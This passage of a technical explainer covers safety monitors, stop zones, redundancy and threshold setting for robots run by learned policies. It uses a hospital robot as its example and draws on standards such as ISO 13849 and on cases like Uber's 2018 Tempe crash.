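In a hospital, handing control to the policy at that moment would remove the protection when it is most needed. It is safer to stop first and then find a way out of the gap at very low speed.

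### Combining interventions, with a plain stop last

Designers often use several of these methods together. A correction or predictive filter handles most situations smoothly, a slowdown zone limits the speed near obstacles, and a stop zone halts the robot if the other methods fail to keep it clear. The stop comes last because it needs only a distance reading, a zone of the right length and working brakes. It works without solving an optimisation problem or predicting where anyone will go.

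Nav2's tutorial puts the collision monitor at the end of the chain, where no other software can change the command before it reaches the motors. According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, the component uses sensor data directly and bypasses the planners and the obstacle map they rely on, so an error in that map can't disable the final check.

Large systems can have safety layers at every level. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone with four, covering stability, steering commands, the route and task assignment. Problems that an upper layer catches early never reach the lower ones.

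Layers can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. A single system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it is expensive to build. Separate monitors are easier to verify but need a ranking, so the aircraft might climb to avoid the ground and cross the boundary while doing so. Indoor robots face this conflict less often, since stopping usually satisfies every monitor at once.

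The distances at which the speed cap and the final stop take effect also have to fit together. At 1.2 m/s, the cap in the example starts to act when the trolley is 1.02 metres away. If the stop zone has a fixed length of 1.0 metre, the cap has only 2 cm in which to slow the robot before the stop overrides it, so the robot will come to a full stop almost every time. For the cap to be useful, the stop zone has to get shorter as the robot slows down, like the speed-dependent fields in the previous section.

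## Keeping the safety layer independent of the policy

A well-designed stop zone doesn't help if the fault that misleads the policy also disables the monitor. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats two protections at once. The simplest example in a robot is a monitor that relies on the policy's own object detections. If the network overlooks a patient, the robot keeps driving because the monitor has no detection to trigger a stop.

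### How a shared cause cancels the second check

Suppose the policy's network misses one person in 1,000, and so does a monitor with its own sensor and software. If the misses are independent, both overlook the same person one time in a million. Now let β be the share of misses that have a cause common to both. With p as the chance that either one misses, the chance that both do is roughly

βp + (1 − β)²p².

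| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Both miss the same person |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 48,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 100% (the monitor reads the policy's detections) | 1 in 1,000 |

Safety engineers use the same factor for hardware with two redundant channels. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide to the machine safety standard ISO 13849, states that a β of 10% is enough to remove almost all the benefit of redundancy. Because β is hard to estimate for a real machine, the standard uses a checklist worth 100 points. A design needs at least 65, which the standard equates with a β of 2%.

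The checklist gives 20 points for building the two channels on different technology and 15 for physically separating their signal paths. A design with neither can still score exactly 65 from the other items, such as protection against overload, dirt and electromagnetic interference. Those items matter for relays and circuit boards, but two copies of one neural network could earn all those points and still fail to detect exactly the same people. A robot's designers therefore have to check each level for anything the policy and the monitor might share.

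### Separate sensors

Suppose the hospital robot's policy and monitor both use its one laser scanner, mounted at shin height. A bedside table with a thin base and a wide top stands in the corridor. The scanner detects at most the base, so the robot may drive its upper body into the tabletop. If the policy also has a camera, it can steer around the table even though the monitor doesn't react to it.

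Sharing the scanner does not make the monitor any worse, provided that data flows one way, from the scanner to the policy, and the policy can't disturb the scanner. But the designers lose the chance that the policy avoids things the monitor can't detect.

A second sensor costs money, takes up space and uses power, and somebody has to align it and keep it clean. It should also work on a different physical principle from the first. Two laser scanners, for example, can both fail to detect a glass door because their beams pass through it.

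### Raw distances or recognised objects

A monitor that uses raw distances, like the stop zones in the previous section, reacts to a person, a dropped mattress or equipment that wasn't in any training set, but it also reacts to a curtain that blows into the corridor.

A monitor that uses recognised objects can ignore the curtain and avoid a false stop. But it depends on a network to recognise every hazard, and a network trained mostly on people who stand or walk may not recognise a patient lying on the floor under a blanket. Cruise's robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian it had hit even though a side camera still showed her legs. Some designers accept this risk. For example, one 2026 safety guard for self-driving cars relies on the policy's own perception.

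If a monitor must rely on recognised objects, it should at least receive a signal when recognition is doubtful. In their plan for Simplex layers around large general-purpose models, Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors carry over into any scene description built on them. They recommend that the perception software report "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high, together with the evidence and the time of the observation.

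Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) also combine the two kinds of sensing in *CRA*. They match laser readings to objects in a camera image and give each matched object a risk score based on factors such as its estimated weight, speed and temperature, so a running child affects the robot's path more than a chair does. Laser readings that match nothing in the image, such as those from an object the camera software fails to recognise, stay on the map as obstacles. The researchers demonstrated this in a simulated restaurant.

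This suggests that a hospital robot can use recognition to be more careful, but must never use it to delete a distance reading or shrink the protective field below the stopping distance. Under this rule, the robot still stops when the curtain blows into that field. Designers can reduce the delay by using recognised objects for the outer slowdown zone and raw distances for the stop zone, so that the robot keeps its speed until the curtain is close.

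### Separate processors

Even a monitor with its own sensor can fail along with the policy if both run on one computer, because the policy might use up the memory or the operating system might freeze. Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines of ordinary software and two to three per 1,000 lines of well-written software. At the lower rate, a monitor of 2,000 lines contains about five errors. They put the number in a PC operating system at up to 50,000, and a monitor that runs on one is exposed to those errors too.

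A second computer solves most of this but adds weight, cost and power consumption. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) instead separate the policy from the safety layer on a single chip, using a hypervisor. This is a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it into virtual machines, each with its own processor cores, memory and devices. One virtual machine runs the neural network under Linux, and the other runs the monitor and the safe controller. The second also controls the sensors needed for safety and the connection to the motors, so the network can only send it a suggested command.

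Their first test was an inverted pendulum, here a rod on the end of a rotating arm. The network ran on three processor cores, and the safe side had one core and an operating system designed for precise timing. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the rod and arm. The safe controller could still recover the balance while the index was below 1. It took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1, so that control didn't keep switching between it and the network. When the researchers pushed the rod hard, the safe controller took over, steadied it and handed back control.

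A strict guarantee would require the monitor to check where the rod will be one step later, as the monitors in earlier sections do. Nesti and colleagues left this check out to save computing time. They argue that their estimate of the recoverable region is cautious enough, and the omission never caused a failure in their experiments. That is reasonable for a pendulum in a laboratory, but it means part of the guarantee rests on experiments instead of proof.

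The second test is closer to the hospital robot. A four-wheeled rover drove along a 20-metre course of corridors about 2 metres wide, with two turns. The safe side reduced the laser readings to three distances, one ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. As obstacles came closer, it capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and then stopped the rover until a person confirmed that it could continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe side triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.

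They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, and the speed caps took effect in the turns and briefly on the straight. The rover finished the course without a stop or a collision.

But the attack exposes a weakness in the design. The researchers had kept the side zones small to avoid false stops in the narrow corridor, and they considered this safe partly because the network could never command more than 1 m/s. Their safety argument therefore relied on a speed limit in the network, the component that the design treats as untrustworthy, and the attack removed that limit. One successful run doesn't show that the small zones are enough without it.

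The network also steered by the same three distances that the monitor used, and the rover used its camera only to recognise a QR code at the end of the course. A fault in the laser sensor would have given both the network and the monitor wrong distances. The experiment is good evidence that separate virtual machines can contain bad commands, but it does not test separate perception.

Isolation also took a lot of engineering. The rover's safe side needed two cores because it ran a stripped-down Linux and standard robot software, and the team had to divide the network and USB ports between the two sides. Both sides still share one chip and one power supply.

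### Watchdogs and loss-of-signal stops

A frozen computer can't send a warning, so the rest of the robot has to treat missing signals as a fault. A watchdog is a timer that another component must keep resetting. If the component doesn't reset it in time, the watchdog triggers the safe response.

Nesti and colleagues' monitor does this for the network. If no fresh command arrives in time, the safe controller takes over. In 10,000 measurements on the pendulum, the complete exchange between the two sides took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, against a deadline of 4 milliseconds. At one cycle every 4 milliseconds, 10,000 cycles cover only 40 seconds, so the network will probably miss a deadline now and then. A missed deadline does no harm as long as the safe controller can balance the rod by itself.

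A longer deadline causes fewer false stops but leaves the robot unprotected for longer. Suppose the hospital robot's safety controller waits 0.3 seconds before it treats the scanner as failed. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 45 cm in that time. If a person could appear just as the connection fails, the protective field has to be 45 cm longer.

A faulty camera driver can send the same image repeatedly and on time, so the safety layer must check more than whether messages arrive. Hauke and colleagues list repetition among the faults that a safety-related data connection must handle, along with loss, delay, corruption and messages in the wrong order. The usual remedies include time limits, timestamps and sequence numbers. The sequence number has to come from the sensor, because software later in the pipeline could keep increasing it while the image stays the same.

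The watchdog must also run on separate hardware from the component it monitors, or one freeze will stop both. It checks only that commands arrive on time, so a policy that sends a dangerous command every tenth of a second will never trigger it.

The same principle applies to radio links. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text on European machine safety rules, lists a requirement that a wirelessly controlled machine stop automatically when it doesn't receive the correct signal.

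### Brakes that close without power

A stop command has no effect if the component that carries it out has failed. If the motor controller does all the braking, a fault in it can leave the robot rolling even when the monitor correctly commands a stop.

Many machines therefore have spring-loaded brakes that an electric current holds open, so any loss of power applies them. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the ISO 3691-4 standard for driverless trucks calls for brakes that act when the power supply is interrupted and when the truck loses control of its speed or steering. The brakes must also stop the truck within the range at which it detects people.

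These brakes add weight and use power whenever the robot moves. They can also stop the robot more abruptly than its motors would, which matters if it is carrying drinks or blood samples. If the battery goes flat, the robot stays locked in place, possibly in the middle of a narrow corridor, until someone releases the brakes by hand. Designers can reduce these problems by using the motors for ordinary stops and keeping the spring brakes for faults.

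### Performance level d and driverless trucks

ISO 13849 turns the reliability of a safety function into a number: how often, on average, it suffers a dangerous failure, meaning one that would prevent it from working when needed. Lundteigen gives the five performance levels (PL), here with the rates converted to years of continuous operation:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
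|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The performance level (PL) applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. When the components work in series, engineers add up their failure rates. Designs for PL d usually have either two channels, so that one fault can't disable the safety function, or one reliable channel that the machine tests regularly.

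ISO 3691-4 applies these performance levels to driverless trucks. It sets a level for each safety function based on the hazards involved, according to the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021). The functions include overspeed detection, steering, stability, emergency stops and the detection of people in the truck's path.

*LD series main safety functions*, from the manual for a family of mobile robots, uses EN 1525, an older European standard for driverless trucks. The manual lists PL d as the requirement for the emergency stop, laser detection of people and speed limits. Laser detection has two channels and a rate of 0.000000633 dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 180 years. The emergency stop's rate is about 19 times lower.

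At a rate of one failure in 180 years of operation, a fleet of 500 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year would have more than one failure a year. Each failure leaves a robot unable to detect people until the fault is found, and an injury can occur only if a person is in the way during that time.

The Nav2 Collision Monitor is independent of the planners but still depends on the robot's ordinary computer. According to Nav2, it runs "at the CPU level" and has no hard real-time safety certification. It accepts data from any sensor, including uncertified ones, and the operating system is not guaranteed to run it on time.

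Suppose a robot's scanner, safety controller and brakes together have 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, which is PL d. Its designers then route the stop signal through an ordinary computer that freezes once every five years, leaving the last speed command active. This adds 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour and lowers the safety function to PL a. A separate watchdog would catch many of these freezes, but the designers would have to include its reliability in the calculation.

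Hauke and colleagues explain that the 2015 edition of ISO 13849 allows standard programmable components in safety functions up to PL b. It also allows them in PL c and d functions, without evidence of how their built-in software was developed, if there are two channels with different technology and enough fault detection. An ordinary computer could therefore serve as one channel of a PL d function, but a Nav2 monitor on its own lacks the second channel. The monitor is better used to slow the robot early, so that a certified scanner seldom has to stop it.

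Performance levels are based on faults in the equipment. A scanner that works perfectly but can't detect a tabletop has not failed in this sense, and neither has a network that misses one person in 1,000. Yet a robot that relies on that network and meets ten people an hour would miss one every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the highest failure rate that PL d permits. The two rates measure different things, but the gap shows why a certificate for the computer gives little assurance about a monitor that depends on a network.

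### Monitors for unfamiliar input

The monitors described so far detect obstacles or broken equipment. Another kind checks whether the policy's input resembles its training data, because learned policies tend to make mistakes when it doesn't.

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, detected unfamiliar scenes with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error indicates that the scene is new. Their robot followed a learned policy in familiar places, where it drove 50% faster than a safe baseline, and returned to the safe behaviour elsewhere.

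*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) builds the detector into the policy. It retrains the policy so that its internal summary of a familiar image stays close to a standard statistical pattern, then measures how far its summary of each new image departs from that pattern. In tests on a four-legged robot, with 20 trials for each type of problem, the detector responded every time to blacked-out cameras and blocked paths, and 18 times when an obstacle suddenly appeared close to the robot.

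The sudden obstacle matters most for collisions. Two misses in 20 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as 28%. Wang and colleagues show false alarms only as curves over a range of thresholds, so no single false-alarm rate can be compared with these detections. After the retraining, the success rate on one of two ordinary navigation tasks also fell from 90% to 80%, although a difference that small could be chance.

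Two papers from October 2026 give both rates. The monitor in *MOON* raises an alarm when a robot following written directions seems to be lost. The monitor in *OGAM* checks whether a robot arm's policy has its attention on the right object.

| Monitor | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| *MOON*, first benchmark (R2R-CE) | 56% | 13.0% |
| *MOON*, second benchmark (RxR-CE) | 46% | 8.0% |
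| *OGAM*, four robot-arm policies | 87–100% | 3–5% |

*MOON* does much worse, though getting lost is probably harder to recognise than reaching for the wrong object. Its alarms came a median of 13 steps after the robot left the route on the first benchmark and 21 on the second. Such alarms may still help a lost robot, but they come far too late to prevent a collision.

Its false alarm rates also exceeded their targets of 10% and 7.5%. The researchers had set the thresholds using new routes through the training buildings, then tested the monitor in unseen buildings. A hospital that buys a robot calibrated elsewhere should expect the same problem.

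In most of the failures that *OGAM* did not detect, the policy attended to the right object but physically missed it. *OGAM* also notes that the observed false-stop rates do not bound future rates.

### Why these monitors are not fully independent

All these monitors learn from data what counts as normal, so they have the same basic weakness as the policy. Nobody can list in advance the inputs on which either will be wrong.

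Some detectors also share parts with the policy, for good reason. Wang and colleagues argue that external detectors can't access the policy's internal processing and tend to raise too many alarms, because much of what is new in an image has no effect on driving. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reuses the policy's image encoder, which turns an image into a compact summary. It looks for anomalies in that summary because they are better signs of failure than unusual pixels.

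But if the encoder discards the faint outline of a white blanket against a white wall, the summary looks like an empty corridor, so the policy keeps driving and the monitor detects nothing unusual. This is the common-cause failure described at the start of the section, but it occurs deeper inside the network.

A completely separate detector avoids that fault, but it still measures unfamiliarity rather than the danger of a collision. It may flag a new poster on the wall, which is harmless, and miss a trolley that rolls into the robot's path because the robot has passed it many times before.

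These monitors are still useful for early warning. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) suggests that a monitor inside the policy could send its score to a separate supervisor, which would call for help or hand over to a validated stopping routine. The paper tests only the scores, and says that real use would first require measuring false alarms, misses and warning time.

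If such a monitor can only slow or stop a wheeled indoor robot, a miss leaves the robot no less protected than it was without the monitor. But a miss can make the robot less safe if designers let it drive faster in scenes the monitor classifies as familiar, which is how Richter and Roy's robot gained its extra speed. A hospital robot should therefore drive slowly enough in familiar places for the raw-distance monitor to stop it in time when the learned monitor is wrong.

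## Setting the threshold between false stops and missed hazards

Even an independent monitor needs a threshold, which is the distance, time or risk value at which it intervenes. Since a threshold that catches more hazards also causes more false stops, the best setting depends on how often encounters are dangerous and how serious each kind of error is.

### Why most stops are false

Suppose a hospital's robots pass 10,000 people a day, and one of those encounters would end in a collision if the robot drove on. The monitor stops the robot in 99% of dangerous encounters and in 0.1% of safe ones. Over 100 days, the fleet can expect these results:

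| | Robot stops | Robot drives on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous encounters | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 safe encounters | 1,000 | 998,900 |

The robots make about ten false stops for each justified one, although the monitor handles 99.9% of safe encounters correctly. This happens because the base rate, the share of encounters that are dangerous, is so low that even a tiny error rate on safe encounters produces more stops than all the real dangers together.

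Better detection hardly changes this ratio. Even if the monitor caught every danger, it would make ten false stops for each justified one. The designers would have to cut the false stop rate to 0.01% to bring the ratio down to one to one. If only one encounter in a million were dangerous, the original monitor would make about 1,000 false stops for each justified one.

Nurses who work near these robots will correctly conclude that most stops are false alarms, but this doesn't mean the monitor is too cautious. When it stops a robot, the chance of real danger is 99 in 1,099, or 9%, and few people would let a robot drive on with a 9% chance of hitting a patient.

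### When a stop is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of a collision if the robot drives on. A false stop costs C_stop and a collision costs C_collision, in any common unit. If the robot drives on, its expected cost is p × C_collision. If it stops, the stop is wasted with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_stop. Stopping is cheaper when

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_collision).

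If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a false stop, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a collision exceeds about one in 10,000. By this standard, the hospital's monitor stops too rarely. It makes ten false stops a day, but the one hazard it misses every 100 days does as much harm, on average, as 100 false stops a day.

The threshold should be higher if stopping is itself dangerous. Suppose each stop carries a 0.1% chance of an equally costly rear-end collision, as it might for a car in traffic. A false stop then costs 1 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 11, which raises the threshold about elevenfold, to 0.0011. False stops and missed hazards would then cost the fleet about the same in total.

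Most monitors measure distances, so designers have to convert the probability into a distance. In the first section's example, a person at 50 cm calls for a stop, a person at 80 cm doesn't, and readings scatter around the truth by 10 cm. A reading of 65 cm is equally likely from either person. It therefore leaves the probability of danger at the base rate, and if that is one in 10,000, stopping and driving on cost the same. The best threshold is then 65 cm, but it moves when the assumptions change:

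| Assumptions | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| One encounter in 10,000 is dangerous, costs of 1 and 10,000 | 65 cm |
| The same, but each stop has a 0.1% chance of a collision from behind | 57 cm |
| One encounter in 100 is dangerous, costs of 1 and 10,000 | 80 cm |

Under the last set of assumptions, the robot would stop for about half of the people who are in no danger, which would make it nearly useless on a busy ward. Improving the sensor helps far more than adjusting the threshold. At 65 cm, the combined penalty for the two errors is about 1,340 units per 10,000 encounters, and halving the scatter to 5 cm cuts this to about 27.

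### Disputed costs and phantom braking

The inputs to the cost rule are hard to agree on. The robot's owner pays for time lost to false stops, while a patient suffers the injury from a missed hazard, so they have reason to value the two errors differently. If the owner puts the cost of a collision at 1,000 instead of 10,000, the threshold rises tenfold.

The risk of a collision from behind is also uncertain. Some evidence comes from phantom braking, in which a car slows sharply for no visible reason. NHTSA opened an investigation into phantom braking in about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports.

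According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), cars at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The investigators identified no collisions. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and reports of unexpected braking later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

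If those 25,900 reports were independent and typical, zero collisions would put the risk below about one in 8,600 at 95% confidence. The stopping threshold would then only double. But this is weak evidence about driverless cars, because most of these slowdowns were brief and a human was there to end them. A car that stops and stays stopped in a fast lane is a greater danger to the traffic behind. The complaints also concerned cruise control and Tesla's driver assistance features, not the separate emergency braking system. NHTSA says that closing the case does not rule out a safety defect.

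### Why standards set a fixed floor

Regulators usually set a minimum level of protection that every machine must provide, rather than letting manufacturers choose their own thresholds by weighing false stops against missed hazards. The American standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127, requires cars to avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in track tests, with systems that activate at speeds up to 90 mph. Manufacturers must meet the standard even if they consider false stops expensive.

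One reason for a fixed floor is that regulators can check it. They can test on a track whether a car stops for a dummy, but not whether a computer's estimate of a 0.0001 collision probability is correct. Another reason is that manufacturers hear from customers annoyed by false stops far more often than from pedestrians their cars failed to protect, so they have an incentive to build cars that intervene too late.

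Whoever chooses the tests still has to weigh false stops against missed hazards. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from 2029 to 2031. The regulator said current systems had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and asked for data on false braking and its dangers. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the proposal "an unnecessary delay" that puts road users at risk.

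A hospital can combine the two approaches. The stop zone should never be shorter than the stopping distance plus its supplements, however much delay this causes. Designers can use the cost rule to set anything beyond that minimum, such as how early the robot begins to slow down.

### Waiting for a second detection

The simplest way to reduce false stops is to wait until the sensor has detected an obstacle more than once. Suppose the robot's scanner scans every 40 milliseconds and dust causes a false detection in one scan out of 10,000. A monitor that reacts to single scans would stop the robot nine times an hour. If it required two detections in a row, and the errors were independent, it would stop for dust about once in 1,100 hours.

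Each extra scan delays braking by 40 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 6 cm. The protective field has to be 6 cm longer to compensate, so it will contain a few more harmless objects. The extra scan is still well worth it for filtering out random errors such as dust.

Waiting for more scans before stopping helps much less with errors that last. A curtain that blows into the corridor stays there for a second or more, long enough for 25 scans. If the monitor waited for the curtain to clear, the robot would travel another 1.5 metres, which is more than its stopping distance.

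The scanner can also miss a real person in some scans. If it detects a thin leg in 90% of scans, a rule that requires three detections in a row triggers within three scans only 73% of the time, because a single miss restarts the count. A rule that requires two detections in any three scans triggers within three scans 97% of the time. It would cause about twice as many false stops from dust as a rule that requires two in a row, but still fewer than one every 500 hours.

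### Uber's one-second delay

Uber used a much longer delay in its self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US investigation report, reconstructs what the car's software did:

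| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | She is again an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
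| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The software predicts a collision, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

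The delay applied only in what Uber defined as emergencies, when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking very quickly. The software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

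Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms.

In that second, the car travelled about 19 metres. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software predicted the collision, it would have reached the woman at less than 20 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit in place, the car would still have reached her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would not have been enough.

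Another rule made matters worse by restricting hard braking after the delay. The software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gradually. The cost rule doesn't justify this, because a collision at 20 mph does much less harm than one at 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems, not because of false alarms. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. In these simulations, its emergency brake avoided the collision 17 times and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph the other three times.

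The investigators found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The operator had been streaming a video on a phone, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. They accepted that a short delay before braking may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but the car then depends on its other protections. Uber had switched off the car's factory automatic braking and relied on a single operator, who was distracted.

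After the collision, Uber gradually shortened the delay, checked the effect, and then removed it, an experiment it could have run before the collision. It also let the software brake hard even when that could only soften an impact, and kept Volvo's emergency brake active, solving the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own sensors. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25.

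### Why a fighter jet can wait

Auto GCAS, the system that stops fighter jets from hitting the ground, also waits before it intervenes. AFRL, the US Air Force research laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin, says the recovery starts "at the last instant". Waiting avoids false alarms, because most pilots who fly towards the ground pull up in time themselves.

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes a monitor that predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of ground heights, and triggers an automatic pull-up only if a collision is very likely. Because doing no harm ranks above preventing collisions, the system switches itself off if it can't verify its sensor readings. A hospital robot that loses its scanner should stop instead.

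The results so far support this order of priorities. According to the FAA VAIL Project, no F-16 had flown into the ground under a pilot's control in the more than eight years since the air force installed the system.

Both Uber and the designers of Auto GCAS delayed intervention to avoid false alarms. Auto GCAS waits only while the aircraft can still recover, but Uber's software began waiting when it was already too late to avoid a collision within its braking limits. A delay is acceptable if the machine can still avoid the collision when the delay ends, so designers have to include the delay in the stopping distance.

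A fighter jet's override can safely intervene late because hills don't move, the map shows where they are, and the aircraft climbs very well. The hospital robot has good brakes for its speed, but people can change direction in a fraction of a second. Its override can also intervene late for walls and parked beds, but should respond earlier to anything that might move.

### Narrowing the zone

Removing the foot supplement narrows the hospital robot's protective field by 15 cm on each side, which reduces false stops for people and objects beside its path.

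Besides putting feet at risk, narrowing the field delays the response to people who step into the path. Someone moving sideways at 1.6 m/s takes about 0.09 seconds to cover those 15 cm, which is about the delay that two extra scans would add. At full speed, the robot travels 14 cm in that time.

Extra scans help in a dusty storeroom, where the false detections are random. A narrower field helps where a robot regularly passes beds parked along a wall, since repeated scans would still detect the beds. With a narrower field, the robot should also slow down to make up for the lost warning time.

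### Learning the margin from the scene

A fixed margin is often too large in a narrow passage and too small in the open, where a robot has room to stay farther from obstacles. In *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation*, Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to adjust its margin to its surroundings. One neural network proposes 16 paths from colour and depth images, a second scores them, and the robot follows the path with the best score.

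The score depends on a margin for each point along the path. This margin is 0.1 metres plus a learned amount based on the distance to nearby obstacles, how sharply that distance changes and how far along the path the point lies. Paths score lower if they come closer to obstacles than the margin, bend sharply or take detours. The detour penalty is weaker near obstacles, to make the robot less likely to take a risky shortcut.

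During training, a "teacher" scores paths using an exact map of the distances to obstacles, which is available only in simulation. A "student" network then learns to predict these scores from camera images. The robot uses the student, so it doesn't need a map.

The researchers compared this with NavDP, a similar system with a fixed margin. They ran 300 simulated trips in each of three tests and also tried both systems on a Unitree G1 humanoid:

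| Test | Fixed margin | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| First set of buildings (HM3D) | 71.0% | 78.3% |
| Second set of buildings (MP3D) | 62.7% | 68.0% |
| Trained on the first set, tested on the second | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| Real corridor, apartment and laboratory | 25 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The simulated results consistently favour the learned margin, but the difference on the real robot could easily be chance.

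The effect of the learned margin shows more clearly in another test, where the researchers had the robot attempt gaps that left no room for a detour. When the minimum width the robot needed was 60% of the gap, both systems got through. At 75%, the system with a fixed margin of 0.5 metres stopped, while the one with the learned margin continued. At 90%, neither went through. For a robot that needs 0.6 metres, these gaps would be 1.00, 0.80 and 0.67 metres wide.

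The learned margin therefore prevents some false stops, but it doesn't measure danger. Training penalizes any difference between the margin and the available space, so the margin shrinks in narrow passages regardless of the danger. A smaller margin is sensible between two walls, but a robot passing between a wall and a patient who might step sideways needs more space than the passage offers, so it should slow down or wait.

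Without the penalty, the success rate in the first set of buildings fell to 63.3%, lower than the 69.0% the system achieved without its safety term. Hu and colleagues report success rates but not separate counts of collisions and timeouts, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from safer driving.

The 0.1-metre minimum also isn't guaranteed, because it is part of the teacher's formula and the student only estimates that formula's result. A hospital could use this system to choose better paths, but it would still need a separate stop zone to enforce the actual minimum.

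### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a margin from measured errors. Suppose installers predict the robot's stopping distance, measure how far it overruns the prediction in 19 test stops, and use the largest overrun as the margin. If the next stop happens under the same conditions, each of the 20 stops is equally likely to have the largest overrun, so the chance that the new one exceeds the margin is at most 1 in 20.

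The general rule works the same way. To cover the next error with probability 1 − α, engineers sort n measured errors from smallest to largest and choose number

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 500 measured errors and α set to 10%, the method uses the 451st smallest. It doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution, but it does assume that a new error comes from the same conditions as the measured ones.

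*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. The filter changes an existing controller's command to the nearest permitted one, without retraining the controller. Every tenth of a second, the filter predicts the cars' speeds and the gap between them one step ahead. It permits a command if the predicted gap is at least 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds, plus a calibrated margin.

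The filter makes this check with up to eight models of the car, which differ in weight, slope and response to commands. The adaptive version also compares its recent predictions with what happened. It enlarges the margin when the errors grow and drops models that fit poorly.

The researchers tested it in 2,400 simulated drives of up to 50 seconds, using 11 learned controllers and one conventional one. A drive counted as safe if the car never came closer than the required gap:

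| Filter | Safe drives | Steps with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function with one car model | 74.4% | 8.1% |
| Fixed calibrated margin | 88.9% | 6.5% |
| Adaptive calibrated margin | 94.3% | 6.6% |
| Larger fixed margin | 95.3% | 6.8% |
| Barrier function with eight car models | 99.0% | 8.0% |

The adaptive filter made the drives safer than the simplest filter did, and it intervened less often. No filter allowed a collision, so "safer" here means less following too closely.

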